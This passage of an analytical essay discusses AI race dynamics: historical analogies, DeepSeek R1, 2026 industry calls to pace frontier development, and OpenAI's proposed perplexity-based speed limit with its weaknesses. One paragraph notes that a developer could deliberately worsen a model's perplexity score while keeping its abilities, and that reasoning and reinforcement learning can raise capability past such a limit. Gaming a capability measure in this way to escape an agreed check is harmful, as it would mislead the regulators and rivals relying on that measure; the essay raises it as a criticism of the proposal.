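The race for the atomic bomb shows the danger of misjudging a rival's progress. Germany's physicists relied on heavy water for their reactor experiments, while the Americans used graphite. Germany had given up on a wartime bomb by 1942, but American officials found this out only in late 1944. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail (quoted in Emery-Xu et al.).

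Secrecy can also prevent a race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons without provoking its rivals to follow, because they didn't know how far it had got. Different designs might also prevent a race if each country thought it was pursuing a different goal. For example, if China put its main effort into robots and America put its main effort into language models, they might not see themselves as competing. This would last only until one country's system began to threaten the other's security.

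The release of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 tested how much rivals can surprise each other when they share a paradigm. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, a record for an American company. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the model impressive and said his company would bring some releases forward, which is the reaction race models predict when a rival turns out to be close.

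Much of the alarming information was already public. DeepSeek had reported in December 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the existing trend, and engineers at Hugging Face started an open project to reproduce R1. The shared paradigm didn't prevent the surprise, but specialists could put the result in context within days because they already knew this kind of system. If DeepSeek had used a brain-inspired design, the same result would probably have taken far longer to interpret, and fear would have had more time to influence policy.

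### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI was already speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic also raised the idea of a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic said the leading companies would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

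*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of AI companies, describes the same trap. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Its 1,171 signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. Of the 1,134 signatories counted by akrolsmir in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), all but 18 are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Few, if any, can be employees of Chinese companies, whose cooperation an international effort would need.

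In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a plan in which companies would admit permanent outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

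The four biggest AI companies responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. The companies' shared methods may have helped, since each could recognise the problem from its own work, but the summer's attacks by AI agents had also made the problem hard to ignore. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as the remaining obstacles.

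The plan could also have opposing effects on the race with China. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip exports and on distillation, so that democracies keep a lead large enough to use some of it for safety. In the race model this raises Δ, but it may also raise e, the enmity, which reduces how much safety a lead of any size provides. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development, and that Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins".

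Companies have since acted mostly on their own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. That is consistent with what its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had said, because he supported a common pace but hadn't promised to slow down alone. On 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI.

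The White House has concentrated on companies' internal controls. At a meeting on 3 December, six companies that had signed its voluntary accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These steps could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but they don't limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump and the Democratic Congress elected in November are likely to clash over regulation, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

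### Agreeing on a pace without a common measure

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared measure of progress in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It tracks how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen in training. For a text of T tokens, the log-perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

A lower score means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. For the newest model, the figure was 2.1. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants companies to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can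 monitor their models better, though he doesn't say where the first limit should be.

The measure makes sense only because rivals share a paradigm. A diffusion language model doesn't predict one token after another, so its developer can usually only estimate a comparable figure. For a robot that learns by handling objects, there might be no comparable figure. Even among similar models, the raw figures are misleading. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total of 760 before dividing by the number of tokens. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, they score 0.76 and 0.61, and the second seems to have passed the limit. Dividing by characters instead corrects this, but both companies would still have to test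 on the same text, and OpenAI's code is private.

A harder problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that written reasoning makes models far more capable without changing their perplexity. A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman adds that a developer could deliberately worsen its perplexity score while barely harming the abilities it cares about. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who still prefers perplexity to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

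Publishing the numbers also gives rivals the information that worried Armstrong and colleagues. OpenAI admits that competitors can now see more clearly where it stands, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no other company's figures are available. If all the companies published their figures and were nearly level, each might hurry more, unless they had already agreed on the speed limit.

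Companies could start with rules that don't require comparing their progress. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that company pauses the related work, and the others do the same once they hear of it. This requires common tests but no common scale for measuring progress. Anthropic now doesn't let a new model that advances the frontier do research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Such a waiting period requires even less common measurement, though someone still has to decide which models count as new.

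If every company waits equally long, their relative positions stay roughly the same, so none has to give up its lead over the others to be careful. But their lead over anyone who doesn't wait shrinks. If the wait stopped all progress, 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of an American lead of six to 12 months. Work that doesn't use the new model can continue, so the actual loss would be smaller, but it would recur with each new generation of models for as long as Chinese companies stayed outside the rule.
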